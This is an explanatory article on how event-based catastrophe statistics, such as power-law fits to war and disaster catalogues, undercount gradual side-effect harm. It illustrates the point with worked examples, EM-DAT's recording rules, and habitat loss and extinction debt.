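# Why gradual side-effect harm escapes event-based catastrophe statistics

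## How the sizes of wars and disasters are turned into probabilities

To estimate how likely a great catastrophe is, forecasters often start from an event catalogue, a list of past wars, epidemics or disasters with the date, place and size of each. They fit a curve to the death tolls and extend it beyond the largest toll on the list. The assumptions statisticians must make to fit the curve determine what it implies about harm that never takes the form of an event, such as the slow decline of a species as farms spread across its habitat.

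### When events start and how large they grow

Much of the statistics of war descends from the work of the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953). His model assumes that wars begin at random times but at a steady average rate, and that their sizes all come from the same distribution. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested both assumptions with modern methods. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) describes the general version of the model, which statisticians of extremes call "peaks over threshold".

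The first part is a Poisson process. If λ is the average number of new events per year, the chance that T years pass without a new event is e^(−λT), however long it has been since the last one. Clauset used the Correlates of War list, a standard catalogue of wars between states with at least 1,000 battle deaths. On that list, 95 wars began between 1823 and 2003, one every 1.91 years on average, so λ is about 0.52 and the chance of two years without a new war is about 35%. Taleb points out that, because the chance doesn't depend on the time already passed, a person can wait more than a century for another war like the Second World War and have no reason to change their expectation.

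The second part concerns severity, the size of one event, here its number of deaths. Severities of wars spread over an enormous range. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, put the median interstate war at 7,900 battle deaths and the Second World War at 16,634,907, about 2,100 times as many. No bell curve can produce numbers like these. Richardson proposed a power law instead:

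P(X above x) = (x / x_min)^(−a), for every x above x_min

The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Under this formula, the chance that an event larger than x is also larger than 10x is 10^(−a), whatever x is. The proportion of wars above 10,000 deaths that also exceed 100,000 is therefore the same as the proportion of wars above one million that exceed ten million. Clauset shows how strange this is by imagining that the heights of Americans followed a power law with the real average of about 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

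When a is 1 or less, the curve has no finite average. The average of any actual list of events is still finite, but it jumps each time a record-breaking event is added and never settles as the list grows.

The x_min in the formula is the fitting threshold. No real quantity can follow a power law all the way down, because the density of the curve grows without limit as x approaches zero. Usually only the largest events fit, and these make up the casualty tail. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, set out a recipe for finding it. They first estimate the threshold and the exponent. Then they check whether the events above the threshold could plausibly have come from the fitted curve, and reject the power law if the p-value of that test is 0.1 or lower. Last, they compare the power law with rival curves. For n events above the threshold, with sizes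 x_i, the estimate of the exponent is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

with a standard error of roughly (α − 1)/√n. Once the statistician has fixed the threshold, the smaller events have no influence on the exponent.

### One tail, three exponents

The formula for the estimate uses the exponent α, while the formula for the power law uses a, and confusing the two is a common error. Writers on power laws usually quote α, the density exponent, which describes how fast the height of the curve falls: p(x) ∝ x^(−α). The exponent a describes how fast the chance of exceeding x falls. That chance is the area under the curve beyond x, which falls one power more slowly than the height, so α = a + 1.

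A third convention comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and rare large values. Its central tool here is the generalized Pareto distribution. Pickands, Balkema and de Haan proved that for a large class of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold u come closer and closer to this one family as u rises:

P(X above u + w, given X above u) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

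Here w is the excess over the threshold, σ sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ sets how heavy the tail is. The curve bends just above the threshold, but when w is many times σ, the 1 in the bracket becomes negligible and the curve approaches a power law with a = 1/ξ. A larger ξ therefore means a heavier tail, whereas a larger a or α means a lighter one.

Mistaking α for a understates the chance of large events. If a reader uses a published α of 1.53 as a, the chance of a tenfold larger event comes out as 10^(−1.53), about 3%, when the correct figure is 10^(−0.53), about 30%. For an event a hundred times larger, the estimate is too low by a factor of 100.

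### What the fits show

Of the 95 interstate wars, 51 lie above the threshold of 7,061 battle deaths, and for these Clauset found α = 1.53 ± 0.07. The error formula gives about the same margin for 51 events (0.53/√51). In the plausibility test, the p-value for the sizes is 0.78, well above the cut-off of 0.1. The p-value for the gaps between wars is only 0.13, so the evidence for steady random arrival is weaker.

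Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, catalogue 565 events between the years 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians. Most are wars, and a few are mass killings by dictatorships. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 331 events above 25,000 deaths and found a shape parameter ξ = 1.4985, with a standard error of 0.12, and a scale parameter σ = 90,620. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average. At that steady rate, a sixty-year period would pass without one slightly more than half the time, so Cirillo and Taleb do not accept the decades since the Second World War as proof that the world has become more peaceful.

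A ξ above 1 again implies an infinite average, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the death tolls so that the world's population, 7.2 billion in their calculation, moves out to infinity. The stretching barely changes historical tolls. Their middle estimate for the Second World War, 73 million deaths, becomes about 73.4 million, while a toll of 3.6 billion would become about 5 billion. They fit the tail on the stretched scale and then convert back, which gives a finite average they call the shadow mean. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, with every toll scaled up to today's population, the shadow mean is about 37 million, while the plain average of the recorded tolls is about 18 million. The difference comes from very large wars that the curve allows but that have not yet happened.

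Disasters have power-law exponents similar to those of wars. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, fitted power laws to data for 1900 to 2013 from EM-DAT, an international disaster database. For all 16,295 disasters, including epidemics and droughts, they found α = 1.48 ± 0.03 above 5,000 deaths. The exponent was 1.51 for earthquakes alone, 1.65 for storms and 1.81 for miscellaneous accidents. They suggest that wars and disasters may share some underlying mechanism. A few similar exponents are weak evidence for that, but they do explain why forecasters use the same tools for both.

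| Catalogue | Fitting threshold (deaths) | Published exponent | a | α = a + 1 | ξ = 1/a | Chance of a tenfold larger event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 | 7,061 | α = 1.53 | 0.53 | 1.53 | 1.89 | 30% |
| Armed conflicts, years 1–2015 | 25,000 | ξ = 1.50 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 21% (far tail) |
| Disasters, 1900–2013 | 5,000 | α = 1.48 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 2.08 | 33% |

### A worked example

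Under Clauset's fit, the tail consists of wars with more than 7,061 battle deaths. A war that has passed any given size in the tail has a probability of 10^(−0.53), about 30%, of ending up at least ten times that size.

In Cirillo and Taleb's fit, the chance that a conflict's toll grows at least tenfold approaches 10^(−0.667), a little over 21%, as the toll rises. The chance is higher near the threshold, where their curve bends. With their values of ξ and σ, a conflict that has passed 25,000 deaths has about a 35% chance of passing 250,000. The chance is about 23% from 250,000 to 2.5 million and about 22% from 2.5 million to 25 million. The cap set by world population starts to matter only for far larger tolls. The gap between Clauset's 30% and Cirillo and Taleb's 21% overstates the difference between the two results. One standard error either way moves Clauset's figure between 25% and 35%,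 and Cirillo and Taleb's between 19% and 24%. Clauset's catalogue also counts only battle deaths, while Cirillo and Taleb's counts all deaths.

To get a forecast, one multiplies rate by size. Events above x arrive at the rate λ × P(X above x), so the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−λ × T × P(X above x))

Let x be the toll of the Second World War, 16,634,907. Of Clauset's 95 wars, 51 are in the tail, and a tail war has a chance of (16,634,907 / 7,061)^(−0.53), or about 1.6%, of reaching that toll. The chance for any new war is therefore about 0.9%. About 52 new wars begin in a century, so the formula gives a 37% chance of at least one as deadly as the Second World War. Clauset's own figure is 43%. It is an average over many curves, each refitted to a resampled version of the list, and the heavier-tailed curves probably raise the average.

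Small changes in the exponent α greatly change the estimated probability of very large wars. Two standard errors either side of the estimate of 1.53 are 1.39 and 1.67. The chance that a tail war reaches the size of the Second World War is about 4.8% if α is 1.39 and about 0.55% if it is 1.67. This is a ninefold difference, yet the two curves are hard to distinguish with data on only 51 wars.

### Is it really a power law?

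The last step of the recipe, comparing the power law with other curves, has not settled whether the sizes of wars follow a power law. The main alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve. It fits the interstate wars about as well as the power law does, and when statisticians try a wide range of curves on the whole list, several fit better than either. Clauset notes that the sizes below 7,061 curve more than a simple power law would.

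Lognormal and power-law curves give broadly similar probabilities within the range of past wars, including for another war on the scale of 1939–45. For a war that kills a billion people, the probability depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chose. Under a lognormal, the chance that an event that reaches a given size will reach ten times that size keeps shrinking as the size increases, whereas under a power law it stays at 30% until world population limits it. The evidence for a heavy tail is much stronger than the evidence for its exact shape, and none of the candidate curves makes the chance of enormous wars negligible.

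### What the model assumes

A forecaster who wants to get from a catalogue to a probability by this route has to accept four assumptions.

1. Harm comes in separable events. The rate λ is a number of events per year, so someone has to decide where one event stops and another begins, even for something as sprawling as the Mongol invasions.

2. Each event has a measurable size. A rough figure is enough. The sources behind Cirillo and Taleb's catalogue put the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China anywhere from 8 to 36 million deaths, and the Second World War from 48 to 85 million. When Cirillo and Taleb drew each toll at random from between its lowest and highest estimates, ξ hardly moved. But every x_i in the formula has to be some number, and an event without a toll cannot enter it.

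3. Events are independent. The size of one war carries no information about the size of the next, and the timing of wars carries none about their sizes. Cirillo and Taleb defend this by pointing to distance: the An Lushan rebellion can hardly have depended on the Arab siege of Constantinople in 717. The world wars are a harder case. Cirillo and Taleb accept that the causes of the second lay largely in the first, and argue only that the death toll of 1944 did not depend on that of 1917.

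4. The process stays the same over time. Clauset counted 19 large wars (26,625 battle deaths or more) from 1823 to 1939 and only five from 1940 to 2003. He then simulated histories in which nothing ever changes, and about 62% of them contained a stretch at least as quiet as the second period. By his estimate the quiet would have to last roughly another century before it counted as good evidence of change. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, disagree. They used a different catalogue, Project Mars, which has 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and found that the rate at which new wars arrive dropped sharply after 1950. They also object that the Correlates of War list leaves out many nineteenth-century wars outside Europe, which makes that century look more peaceful than it was and hides a later decline. Their case against a constant λ is a strong one, partly because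 Clauset's test has so few large wars to work with that it would miss all but a dramatic change. A forecaster can repair the model by using a lower λ for the years since 1950, though that still takes for granted that the new rate will hold.

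## What the records count as one event

A model of separate events depends on how record-keepers group individual deaths into a flood, a famine or a war. The grouping rules differ between records, and they determine how many events there are, how large each one is, and which deaths belong to no event. Gradual side-effect harm, which builds up over years as a by-product of some other activity, is often not counted as part of any event.

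### Disasters with a first and a last day

Chatterjee and Chakrabarti fitted their disaster exponents to data from EM-DAT. A research centre at the University of Louvain in Belgium set up this database in 1988 to support emergency management. Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues (2025) report in *EM-DAT* that it listed more than 26,700 disasters by August 2024.

EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* defines a disaster as "an unforeseen and often sudden event" that overwhelms local capacity, so that people have to ask for outside help. Wars, terrorism and other violence do not count. To be recorded, a disaster must also meet at least one of the tests in EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*: ten or more people dead or missing, 100 or more affected, or a call for international assistance or declaration of emergency. If a past disaster lacks reliable figures, the staff may accept a description instead,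 such as that it was the worst in the region.

An activity that kills 1,000 people a year passes the numerical tests, since it kills ten people about every four days. The definition of an event still excludes it, because the deaths are predictable from the previous year's toll and do not overwhelm local capacity on any particular day. Governments also seldom declare an emergency over a condition that has not changed for twenty years.

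The format of an entry also makes gradual harm hard to record. Delforge and colleagues list its fields, which include the disaster's start and end dates (year, month and day), the country, and the total deaths. The staff take the dates from source documents and publish an entry only when they have at least two distinct sources. The news agency Agence France Presse contributed figures to 9,366 entries for 2000 to 2023, three times as many as any other source. News agencies report incidents, so when a harm has no incident, the staff have no report to start from and no start date to enter.

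Drought is among the slowest hazards that EM-DAT covers, and it shows how slow harm can be undercounted even when it meets the definition. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* acknowledges that the database fails to capture deaths from drought, because reporters overlook them as an indirect effect. A drought may have an entry, with dates and a count of people affected, that omits most of the deaths. Floods have a milder version of the problem. The direct toll covers people who die during the flood, and the indirect toll covers those who die afterwards in disease outbreaks when sanitation fails. The indirect toll is sometimes higher, but EM-DAT's sources report it less often. An entry with most of its deaths missing probably falls below the threshold a statistician uses to fit the tail, so it is almost as bad for that purpose as no entry.

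It is also hard to say when an epidemic or a heatwave becomes a disaster. PreventionWeb's *What makes an epidemic a disaster* summarises a study which found that EM-DAT has no standard method for deciding which outbreaks to include. The experts in that study wanted deaths and confirmed cases as the main indicators, and agreed that an epidemic becomes a disaster when it disrupts society, especially the healthcare system. By that standard, a disease that hospitals have learned to cope with would be left out, however many people it killed. Most heatwave deaths look like ordinary heart or lung failure and become visible only when someone compares the number of deaths with the number expected (excess mortality), so the record depends heavily on who is counting. Seven countries account for 32% of the 275 heatwaves that EM-DAT records between 2000 and 2024, and heatwaves in sub-Saharan Africa often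 go unrecorded.

EM-DAT also leaves out harms that are too small to enter individually. A road crash that kills ten people goes into the database, but one that kills nine and injures a few more does not. Most road deaths happen in crashes that kill one or two people, so few of them appear in EM-DAT, even though transport accidents are its most common kind of technological disaster. The team also reports that, among the disasters in the database, low-mortality events together kill more people than high-mortality ones. This is surprising because, with an exponent like Chatterjee and Chakrabarti's, a few enormous disasters should account for most of the deaths in the tail. Whether the two findings conflict depends on where one draws the line between low and high mortality. Studies of particular countries, including one on Colombia, independently support the weaker claim that small disasters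 can add up to a large loss.

### Where one war ends

Compilers of war catalogues also have to decide what counts as one event, even though wars usually have clearer dates than droughts. Cirillo and Taleb discuss "named" conflicts, such as the Mongol invasions or the Hundred Years' War (1337–1453). Historians attached these names later to groups of campaigns with something in common, and each group may never have been a single war. Adding the campaigns together produces one very large conflict where there were many smaller ones. Because historians do this more often for antiquity and the Middle Ages, it also makes the distant past look more violent than it was.

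One remedy Cirillo and Taleb consider is to split any event that lasts longer than 25 years, but they point out that the cutoff is arbitrary, asking, "Why 25 years? Why not 17?"

The choice of time limit can greatly change a single entry. Cirillo and Taleb's catalogue gives the wars of the Three Kingdoms in China, from 220 to 280, as one event with 38 million deaths. If the deaths fell evenly over the sixty years, a 25-year limit would produce two events of about 16 million and one of about 6 million. Each of the two larger events would be about the size of the First World War, which has 15.4 million deaths in the same catalogue. A 17-year limit would produce three events of about 11 million and a smaller one. Elsewhere in the paper, Cirillo and Taleb date the same wars from 184 instead, which would add a rebellion that other lists treat as a separate war.

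Cirillo and Taleb respond by treating every toll as imprecise and showing that the estimate holds. Besides redrawing the tolls, they randomly removed up to 10% of the events above 25,000 deaths and refitted the curve. They did this 100,000 times, and the shape parameter ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the runs. In another 100,000 lists, made by resampling the original with replacement, ξ was 1 or below in fewer than 0.5%.

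These tests support the estimate against errors in death tolls and random gaps in the records, but the rules leave out slow harm every time. Cirillo and Taleb discuss one systematic gap, the conflicts among the peoples of the Americas before Europeans arrived, for which no written sources exist. They argue that such omissions barely affect the tail, since historians, at least those of Europe, Asia and Africa, would not have overlooked a conflict that killed one or two million people. This argument is reasonable for wars but not for slow harm, because a historian can easily write the history of a period in which an activity killed ten million people over fifty years without describing those deaths as an event.

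Grouping also affects the timing of events. The evidence that large wars arrive at a steady random rate comes from a list that already combines related campaigns into one war. Cirillo and Taleb say the steady rate appears when they combine related conflicts, such as those of the Second World War or the Hundred Years' War. They count Pearl Harbor and the Battle of France together because the two were not independent of each other.

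No agreed list settles such questions. According to *The Mega-Wars That Shaped World History* in The MIT Press Reader, there is no canonical list even of the wars that transformed the world in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* describes a catalogue by the political scientist Peter Brecke, which covers conflicts that cause at least 32 deaths in a year. Brecke tries to include deaths from disease and starvation, which Clauset's list leaves out.

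A forecaster who counts deaths by year instead of by war doesn't have to decide whether the Mongol invasions were one event or several. Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, fitted curves to annual conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000, as a share of the world's population. The same method would suit slow harm if the annual totals included it, but totals of conflict deaths do not.

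### Ten years and one per cent

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tried to find how often something kills a large part of humanity. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour, and kept every event that killed at least 0.1% of the people alive when it began. That left 85 catastrophes: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China appears twice because it is on the lists of both wars and famines.

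He then narrowed the list to "strict" catastrophes, which lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1% of humanity. Seventeen remain, and none of them is a case of forced labour. By the table in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the same post, they are eight famines, five epidemics and four wars. (The text gives five wars and four epidemics, apparently by a slip.)

The time limit and the death threshold both remove events. By the dates and population shares in the draft, four of its 33 wars meet both conditions. Six fail only because they lasted ten years or more, and six fail only because they killed less than 1% of the population. The other 17, among them the Hundred Years' War and the Crusades, fail both.

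An older table in the draft also covers famines and epidemics, and ten of its entries meet the 1% condition but fail only on duration.

| Entry | Dates | Share of humanity killed | Average share per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiping Rebellion with drought and famine | 1850–1873 | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Antonine Plague | 165–180 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Taiping Rebellion alone | 1850–1864 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Four famines in China | 1810–1849 | 4.4% | 1.1% |
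| Yellow Turban Rebellion | 184–205 | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Transition from Ming to Qing | 1618–1683 | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Mongol invasions | 1206–1405 | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| Thirty Years' War | 1618–1648 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| European colonisation of the Americas | 1492–1691 | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Third plague pandemic | 1855–1960 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The last column divides each share by the number of decades the event lasted. Steinhardt's introduction describes a catastrophe as an event that kills 1% of the population within a decade. The top four entries killed more than 1% of humanity in an average decade, so they were not slow by that standard. The Taiping Rebellion also killed 1% within a decade, but it is excluded because the filter applies to the length of the whole event, and the rebellion lasted 14 years. The entries at the bottom were slower. The colonisation of the Americas killed a larger share of humanity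 than either world war, but if the deaths had been spread evenly, they would not have reached 1% in any decade.

The exclusions in the table add up to about 228 million deaths, counting the Taiping catastrophe once, compared with 414 million for the 17 events that Steinhardt keeps.

The Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961 lasted well under a decade and killed 29 million of the world's 2.97 billion people, by the draft's figures. That is 0.98%, which misses the size condition by less than a million deaths. The HIV/AIDS epidemic killed 42 million people between 1981 and 2023, or 0.9%, so it is too small and also too long.

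The totals show only that each of the six cases of forced labour lasted too long, was too small, or both. Duration is the more likely obstacle for most such systems, because people build them to last. The Atlantic slave trade lasted more than three centuries, so a ten-year limit would exclude it whatever its toll.

The filters matter because Steinhardt uses the list to forecast. Eleven of the 17 strict catastrophes began after 1500, which gives a rate of about 2% a year. Among fast events that killed at least 1% of humanity, he finds that frequency is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the death rate. The tail exponent a is therefore about 1, and an event ten times as deadly is about ten times as rare. From this he estimates that catastrophes that kill 10% of humanity occur at a rate of 0.2% a year, or about a 5% chance in 25 years. None of the eleven events since 1500 killed more than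 3.1%, so the estimate for 10% is an extrapolation.

Steinhardt starts from the 5% and adds ten percentage points for AI. If he had dropped the ten-year limit, the number of events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity would have risen by about half, which would have raised the starting rate too. A forecaster may have good reasons to ask only about fast catastrophes, but a reader would then be wrong to take the 5% as the chance of any catastrophe on that scale.

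### Extinctions in million-year bins

Steinhardt also used the extinction of other species as a reference class, partly because there are few human cases. In the fossil record, what counts as one event depends on the time interval used. Fossils rarely show the exact year of an extinction, so palaeontologists divide the past into intervals, count how many groups of species disappear in each, and divide by the interval's length. On average, a species has about a one in a million chance of dying out each year, but the rate varies. Steinhardt reports that with million-year intervals, the rate during mass extinctions is two to ten times this background rate.

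A million-year bin cannot distinguish a sudden loss from a slow one. At the background rate, and leaving aside new species, e^(−1) or about 37% of species survive a million years. If an asteroid also kills three quarters of all species in a single year, about 9% are left at the end. About 9% are also left if there is no asteroid but the extinction rate is 2.4 times the background throughout, since e^(−2.4) is 0.09. In a bin one year wide, the asteroid would show up as a rate more than a million times the background, and the slow loss would still show up as 2.4 times.

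Losses that are slow on a human scale but fast on a geological one can barely show up in such a bin. A table in Steinhardt's draft lists 493 species of mammal heavier than 10 kilograms, of which 168, about a third, died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Humans drove much of this loss by hunting and by changing habitats. The extinction rate over those 40,000 years was about ten times the background rate. Averaged over a million years in which nothing else unusual happened, it would be about 1.4 times the background rate, too low to count as a mass extinction. The losses were also too slow for anyone alive at the time to have recorded them as an event, at about one species every 240 years.

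Fossils can also make a sudden extinction look gradual. The last fossil of a species nearly always dates from before the death of its last member, and the gap tends to be longer for rare species. If an asteroid killed every species in a region on the same day, their last fossils would still lie at different depths in the rock. Palaeontologists call this the Signor–Lipps effect, after Philip Signor and Jere Lipps, who described it in 1982. A pulse in a wide time bin and a gradual decline in the rock are therefore both weak evidence of how quickly species died out.

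### The same ten million deaths, divided four ways

An invented example shows how these decisions affect a fitted tail. Suppose an activity kills 200,000 people a year as a by-product for 50 years, or 10 million in all. One record-keeper enters this as a single event, and another splits it at the halfway point into two events of 5 million deaths each. A third makes 50 annual entries of 200,000, and a fourth makes 600 monthly entries of about 16,700.

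Each version adds its entries to a catalogue of 331 events above 25,000 deaths, the same number as in Cirillo and Taleb's. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the sizes follow a pure power law with an estimated tail exponent a of exactly 0.67. The estimate a is the number of events divided by the sum of ln(x_i / 25,000), where x_i is the death toll of event i, so the sum is 494. A new event of 10 million deaths adds 1 to the count and ln(400), or 5.99, to the sum, and the estimate becomes 332/500 = 0.664. The estimates for the other versions are calculated in the same way.

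| How the record-keeper divides the harm | New events above 25,000 | Events in the tail | Estimated a | Deaths from the slow harm in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One event of 10 million | 1 | 332 | 0.664 | 10 million |
| Two events of 5 million | 2 | 333 | 0.660 | 10 million |
| 50 events of 200,000 | 50 | 381 | 0.637 | 10 million |
| 600 events of about 16,700 | 0 | 331 | 0.670 | none |

The standard error of the original estimate is 0.67/√331, or about 0.037, and even the annual entries change a by less than that. Cirillo and Taleb's claim that their exponent is robust holds up well here, since all four choices give much the same tail.

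The forecast depends on the rate of events as well as the exponent. If the 331 events are spread evenly over 2,015 years, about eight should fall in any 50-year period. With the annual entries, the 50 years of slow harm contain 58, so almost any test would reject a steady rate. The entries are also not independent, because each year's toll can be predicted from the previous year's. The original curve implies about six events above 10 million deaths in 2,015 years. Adding the 50 annual entries raises that to more than eight, although none of the new entries exceeds 200,000 deaths.

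Recording the harm monthly takes it out of the tail, so it has no effect on the forecast. The monthly entries would still be in Cirillo and Taleb's catalogue, which starts at 3,000 deaths, but they would fall below the fitting threshold. Daily entries of about 550 deaths would be too small for the catalogue.

The estimate of a is also stable partly because of the threshold. If the statistician lowered the threshold to 10,000 and the same power law held down to there, about 612 of the original events would lie above it, along with the 600 monthly entries, and the estimate would jump from 0.67 to 0.99. A careful statistician would see the spike at 16,700 and raise the threshold again, which would return the estimate to 0.67 but exclude the harm from the data.

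Entering the harm as a single event of 10 million deaths keeps them together but gives a poor forecast. Based on the refitted curve and the number of events, the chance of another event of at least 10 million deaths in the next 50 years is about 14%. But if the activity continues at the same pace, it will kill another 10 million people in that time.

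## Harm that builds up without an event: habitat loss and slow human deaths

The hypothetical activity that killed 200,000 people a year has real counterparts. Biologists have studied one of them, habitat loss, for decades. When farmers turn a forest into fields, its animals and plants can take generations to die out, although nobody intended to kill them.

1. It is a by-product. The people who cause it want something else, such as crops or electricity, and would get it just as well if the harm never happened.

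2. It builds up over years, and no single incident contains it.

3. Researchers can attribute it only statistically. They can estimate how many deaths an activity adds in a population, but they cannot point to the people who would otherwise have lived.

4. Part of it is committed before it shows. Past changes have already made some later deaths or extinctions unavoidable, unless someone reverses those changes in time.

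### Droughts, long wars and deliberate killing

Slow-onset disasters share most of these features. EM-DAT's *Earth, Wind & Fire* (2026), a yearly summary of the disaster database, cites an estimate of about 71,100 excess deaths in Somalia during 30 months of drought and famine between 2021 and 2024, around 40% of them among children under five. Researchers had to estimate these deaths statistically, and hunger had weakened many of the victims long before they died. Weather usually causes a drought and rain ends it, whereas slow side-effect harm continues for as long as the activity behind it. Somalia is hard to classify because greenhouse gas emissions may have made the drought worse. If they did, the deaths they added are slow side-effect harm and the rest are not.

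A long war usually has start and end dates, and killing enemy soldiers is part of its purpose. The war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is harder to classify. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated 5.4 million excess deaths there between August 1998 and April 2007, most of them from disease and malnutrition. These deaths were a side effect, since no army needed them to win. A compiler who counts indirect deaths could still attribute those that occurred during the war to it. But about 2.1 million came after the war formally ended, when clinics and farms had not recovered. Those later deaths fit all four features, and a catalogue that ends the war at the peace agreement leaves them out.

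Deliberate killing can also be slow. Roughly 1.8 million captives died on ships over the centuries of the Atlantic slave trade. The traders wanted to sell their captives alive, so in one sense these deaths were a by-product. But the trade depended on holding people by force. The traders would have had no business if their captives had escaped unharmed, whereas a power station sells just as much electricity if nobody breathes its smoke. By this test, the slave trade's harm was not a side effect, even though it built up over centuries.

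### How habitat loss removes a species

Habitat loss, the conversion of the land or water where a species lives to another use, is the largest cause of species disappearance worldwide, conservation biologist William Newmark told Utah Public Radio. It rarely kills every animal at once. In most cases, Newmark said, people shrink a large habitat to a small one rather than eliminate it.

Clearing land kills some animals, and others move into the remaining habitat, where residents already hold the territories and eat the food. The population therefore shrinks towards the number the smaller area can support. Roads and fields also cut the remaining habitat into fragments. A patch with ten animals can lose all of them in one hard winter, and if no neighbours can cross the fields, the patch stays empty. Small groups also inbreed, and some animals in them never find a mate.

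At some point births fall below deaths. Suppose a population of 1,000 animals has 200 births and 200 deaths a year. Fragmentation then cuts births to 170 a year per 1,000 animals without changing the death rate, so the population shrinks by 3% a year. About 220 animals remain after 50 years, about 50 after a century, and one after roughly 230 years. No animal dies earlier than it would have in an intact forest. The population dies out because too few young are born to replace the animals that die. The number of deaths per year falls throughout, so even a complete register of deaths would show no excess deaths.

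People seldom see the last member of a species die. The passenger pigeon is an exception. Its last known member, Martha, died in the Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914. The wild flocks had been gone for years by then, so even this exact date is a poor guide to when the harm happened. For most species, biologists can only infer extinction from years of failed searches. The ecologists Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell write in *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011) that no proven direct methods or reliable data exist for verifying extinctions.

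### How many species a smaller area can hold

Because they can't count extinctions directly, ecologists often estimate them from area. Larger areas contain more species, and the usual formula for this, the species-area relation, is

S = cA^z

S is the number of species, A is the area, c depends on the region and the kind of organism, and z sets how quickly S rises with A. The value of z is often 0.25. To estimate a loss, ecologists divide the formula's result for the remaining area by its result for the original area. The constant c cancels, so the share of species that remains is the remaining share of the area raised to the power z. If half the area is left, 0.5^0.25 ≈ 0.84 of the species remain, a loss of about 16%.

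| Share of habitat lost | Species lost if z = 0.15 | Species lost if z = 0.25 | Species lost if z = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 90% | 29% | 44% | 55% |
| 99% | 50% | 68% | 80% |

The early losses are small. With z = 0.25, clearing the first 1% of a forest causes the loss of about 0.25% of its species. When only 10% of the forest is left, clearing another 1% of the original area causes the loss of about 1.5% of the original species, nearly six times as much. Species loss therefore speeds up even when the rate of clearing stays constant. If farmers clear the same amount each year and take 99 years to clear 99% of the forest, half of the total species loss comes from the clearing in the first 81 years and the other half from the last 18.

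### Extinction debt

The species-area relation gives the number of species an area can hold in the end, but not how long the losses take. A forest that has just lost half its area may still contain nearly all its species. Ecologists call the losses still to come an extinction debt, which is the best-studied form of committed harm. David Tilman and colleagues introduced the name in *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994), where they derived the delay from a model of species that compete for sites in a patchy habitat.

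For the strongest competitor, the model comes down to one equation. Let p be the share of all sites the species occupies, D the share that people have destroyed, k the rate at which it colonises empty sites, and m the rate at which it dies out on the sites it holds:

dp/dt = kp(1 − D − p) − mp

In an intact habitat (D = 0), p settles at 1 − m/k. After destruction it settles at 1 − D − m/k, which falls to zero when D reaches 1 − m/k. So the strongest competitor is certain to die out once people destroy a share of the habitat equal to the share it used to occupy. If it occupied 20% of the sites, destroying 20% of the habitat is enough to eliminate it, even though 80% remains.

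As habitat destruction continues, species in the model go extinct in order from the best competitor to the worst. Weaker competitors coexist with stronger ones by colonising empty sites faster. The stronger ones spread slowly, so they suffer most when sites become scarce. Each further loss of habitat causes more extinctions if the habitat is already fragmented.

The delay can be very long. Suppose a plant has m = 0.02 a year, so that each occupied site empties about once in 50 years, and k = 0.025. It occupies 20% of the sites. Then people destroy a quarter of all sites at random, which is just past the threshold. The plant's share drops to 15% at once, then to about 10% after a century, about 4% after 400 years and 1.4% after 1,000. A botanist surveying the area a century after the clearing would find the plant on one site in ten and have little reason to worry about it.

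Tilman thought such delays were already under way. Down To Earth's *Doomed to extinction* (1994) reported his warning that some species that seem to be doing well could die out in the next 100 years or so, even if people preserve all the habitat those species have left. His group based the model on the old fields and prairie of Cedar Creek, a research area in Minnesota.

The model treats habitat as uniform, but most species live in several habitats and may be strong competitors in one and weeds in another. The order of extinctions is therefore less certain than the delay, which requires only that a population fall below replacement and take a long time to die out. The debt can also be avoided if people restore enough habitat in time. If they restored the plant's habitat until only 10% of the sites were missing, the plant in the model would recover to about 10% of all sites, provided that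 some plants were still alive to spread.

### The objection that the relation overstates losses

Extinction estimates based on the species-area relation are almost always much higher than the number of extinctions observed. One explanation is extinction debt, meaning that the missing extinctions are still to come. He and Hubbell argue that much of the gap comes from the method. Ecologists add a species to a species-area curve when they find its first individual, but the species goes extinct only when its last individual is gone. The area that must be lost to cause an extinction is therefore always larger than the area needed to find the species for the first time, according to Scientific American's *Hidden Assumption Inflates Species-Loss Predictions*. Hubbell says that using the curve in reverse to estimate extinctions assumes that "any loss of population, regardless of how small, commits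 a species to extinction".

Jacob Bock Axelsen, Uri Roll, Lewi Stone and Andrew Solow replied that the backward method is correct. Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell answered in *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships* that the method still overestimates extinction because of a sampling artefact.

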